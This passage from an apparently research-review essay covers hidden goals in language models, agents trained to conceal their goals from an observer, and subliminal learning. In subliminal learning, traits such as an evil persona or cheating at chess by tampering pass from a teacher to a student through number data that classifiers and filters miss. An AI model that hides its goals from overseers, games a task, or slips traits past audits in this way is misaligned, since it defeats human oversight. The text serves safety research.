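The question makes more sense if developers treat the goal as random across training runs or agents, and ask what someone without the weights could learn about it. Conmy, Bowman and colleagues (2026) built such a population in *AuditBench*, with 56 language models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret geopolitical loyalties. If the behaviours were equally common, identifying a given model's behaviour would take 3.8 bits.

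We now need to limit the channel from the goal to the model's actions. If the actions carried no information about the goal in any situation, the goal would have no effect and so would be harmless. But if this were true only in the situations that overseers watch, the goal would be hidden from them and could still affect the model's actions elsewhere.

Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, trained agents to control this information. One agent, Alice, knows which of two goals earns a reward. Another, Bob, has to infer the goal by watching Alice. Alice trains alone, with no model of Bob, to maximise

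E[reward] + β · I(A; G | X)

where A is Alice's action, G is the goal and X is the state of the game. A positive β rewards Alice for revealing the goal, and a negative β rewards Alice for hiding it.

Strouse and colleagues calculate the information as the mean Kullback–Leibler divergence between Alice's action probabilities under the actual goal and the average of those probabilities over both goals. They weight the goals equally in every state, even though some states are more common under one goal, so the result is a variational upper bound rather than the exact information.

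In the first game, the goals are the top corners of a five-by-five grid. When trained to reveal the goal, Alice moves towards the correct side from the first step. When trained to hide it, Alice goes straight up for as long as possible before turning. Bob took about 30 percent longer to reach the goal when Alice hid it than when Alice revealed it.

In the second game, each agent needs a key to open the correct door. Alice can take a key that fits only one door, which reveals the goal, or take a detour to get a master key that fits both. Without the penalty, Alice never took the master key, and Bob reached the door first or tied in nearly every game. With the penalty, Alice learned to take the detour in about half the training runs. Against the versions of Alice that learned to do this, Bob won or tied in far fewer than half the games. So the penalty can make an agent give up some reward to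 conceal its goal.

Strouse and colleagues point out that if the information is exactly zero, Bob can't do better than chance. But training with a penalty doesn't guarantee zero, or any other limit, because the agent can accept the penalty when the reward is large enough. The penalty also averages over steps. An agent that acted identically under both goals for 99 steps and differently on the hundredth would reveal an average of only 0.01 bits per step, even though the last step would reveal the goal completely.

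If a model has a harmful goal, a moderate penalty could be worse than none, because it encourages the model to look harmless until its goal matters. Developers would also need to know the possible goals to calculate the penalty, and they usually don't when the goal is hidden.

### When one model trains another

A goal does have to pass through a channel when one model's output trains another model that lacks the goal. Alex Cloud and colleagues found that traits can pass through data that seems unrelated to them, and called this subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. For example, they told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only correctly formatted lists and trained a student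 on 10,000 of them. The student started as a copy of the teacher's base model. They also trained a control student on lists from a teacher without the instruction.

The students often acquired the teacher's preference. In an extension to politicians, one student answered "Donald Trump" about 78 percent of the time, compared with 0.06 percent for the control. The lists showed little sign of a preference. A simple classifier scored 0.53 at separating the lists of a teacher that preferred pandas from control lists, where 0.5 is chance.

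Information theory explains how both results can be true. If the gap between 78 and 0.06 percent held on average over newly generated datasets, the data-processing inequality would require the two sets of lists to differ by at least about 5 nats in total. Spread over 10,000 lists, that minimum is only 0.0005 nats per list, which a classifier that reads one list at a time could easily miss.

Sampling already adds noise to this channel, because each number is a random draw from the teacher's probabilities. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested how much that noise matters in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*. They gave the teacher its trait by adding one fixed vector to its internal activations in most layers. The student was the same model with an adjustable vector in the same places that started at zero. They knew the teacher's vector, so they could directly measure how closely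 the student's vector came to match it.

Some students learned from number sequences using the tokens that the teacher had sampled. Others learned from the same sequences using the teacher's full probabilities for every possible token, which removes the sampling noise. A few hundred sequences with full probabilities were enough to recover the teacher's vector almost exactly, but recovery from sampled tokens remained well below that level even after tens of thousands of sequences.

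Chen and colleagues explain the gap by splitting the teacher's vector into independent directions. For each direction, the student's expected squared error is roughly

(1 − φ)² · δ² + φ² / (Nλ)

where δ is the size of the teacher's vector in that direction, N is the number of sampled tokens, and λ measures how strongly the direction affects the model's predictions of numbers. φ rises from 0 towards 1 as training continues. The first term is the part of the trait that the student hasn't learned yet. The second is sampling noise, which training amplifies most in the directions that barely affect the numbers.

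The student therefore does best when training stops before the noise dominates, which happens later with more data. With 500 sequences, the error was lowest after 100 updates and had risen to 2.76 by 1,000 updates, where 1 is the error of a student that has learned nothing. With 8,000 sequences, the error was lowest after 880 updates. Drawing more samples from the same 500 prompts worked as well as adding new prompts, which suggests that the extra data helps mainly by averaging out the noise.

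In this model, sampling noise means the trait takes more data to learn, but doesn't block it. As N grows, the noise term shrinks towards zero in every direction that affects the numbers, just as repetition gets a message through a noisy covert channel. The experiments support this trend, though recovery with sampled tokens was incomplete. The analysis also assumes that the trait is a single small vector, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether the analysis applies to ordinary fine-tuning.

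*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for a conditional rule, which is closer to a hidden goal. The teachers answered in French if the prompt contained a woman's name. Students were trained on 90,000 rows of numbers, using the teachers' probabilities for the most likely number tokens. They answered in French 23.5 percent of the time when the prompt contained a woman's name, and never when it contained a man's name or no name. A student trained on sampled tokens peaked at 17 percent, using 4.5 million rows. The second experiment also used a different kind of teacher, so sampling noise may not explain all of the fiftyfold difference in data.

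The same study trained students on numbers from a teacher that cheated at chess by tampering with the game. The students tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model. These students also learned from the teacher's probabilities for its most likely tokens rather than from sampled tokens.

Small trials can miss a trait that would transfer with a larger dataset. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained student models on numbers from a teacher model instructed to be evil. Unsafe answers rose from 10.7 percent with 10,000 examples to 33.7 percent with 40,000, compared with 2 percent for a control. In tests of harmless preferences, using a larger number of distinct examples strengthened the transfer even when the total amount of training stayed the same.

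### How reliable is the transfer?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a common method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. They found that transfer was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the prompt. One student named the wolf in 50.4 percent of answers when tested with the system prompt from its training, but in only 12.9 percent with an empty one. The original model's rate was 8.9 percent.

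In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model, so LoRA isn't essential. They also found transfer between models that started from different random weights, though it was usually much weaker. The table shows how often a student's preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student, and how much the preference rose in those cases.

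| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

Other tests give equally uneven results. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports transfer of animal preferences in all eight new tasks, including news summaries. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no transfer in one model, Ministral 8B. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a student from a different model family on a letter-counting teacher's answers, the student did not improve.

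Transfer became stronger when the teacher could write only one-digit numbers, perhaps because the signal was concentrated in fewer distinct tokens. Van der Weijden and colleagues had expected less transfer, since a list of ten one-digit numbers holds at most 33 bits, compared with 100 for ten numbers of up to three digits. Both limits are far above what a student needs to learn one preference from thousands of lists.

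Mutual information was also a poor guide to what a student would learn. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) calculated how much a teacher's first number or other output unit revealed about whether the teacher had a trait. Across twelve settings, the correlation between this measure and actual transfer ranged from −0.13 to 0.44. The measure grouped outputs coarsely and ignored patterns across a sequence, so it could miss much of the signal. In 75 percent of their evaluations, some other trait increased more in the student than the teacher's own trait did. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could make its student favour green.

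A transfer can also happen without showing in the student's behaviour. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that when a teacher had a vector added, its students always learned that vector's direction, whether or not they showed the teacher's preference.

Filters and penalties reduce some transfers but don't limit how much can get through. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) removed a target name from the training objective, but the student's probability of producing it still rose to 0.40 on average, because related words carried the preference. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and Fan (2026) penalised changes along an internal direction linked to a trait. This cut the transfer of malicious responses from 29.55 to 6.45 percent, but developers must know which trait to look for.

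A proof would have to limit how much the whole dataset reveals about the teacher. Suppose developers want no behaviour to be over 2 percentage points more common in the student than in a control. By Pinsker's inequality, it is enough for 10,000 independent lists from the two teachers to differ by at most 0.0008 nats in total, or 8 × 10⁻⁸ nats per list. Private training doesn't guarantee this, because all the lists share the pattern. Noise strong enough to impose the limit for every possible trait would also hide nearly everything else about the teacher, including the skills the student is supposed to learn.
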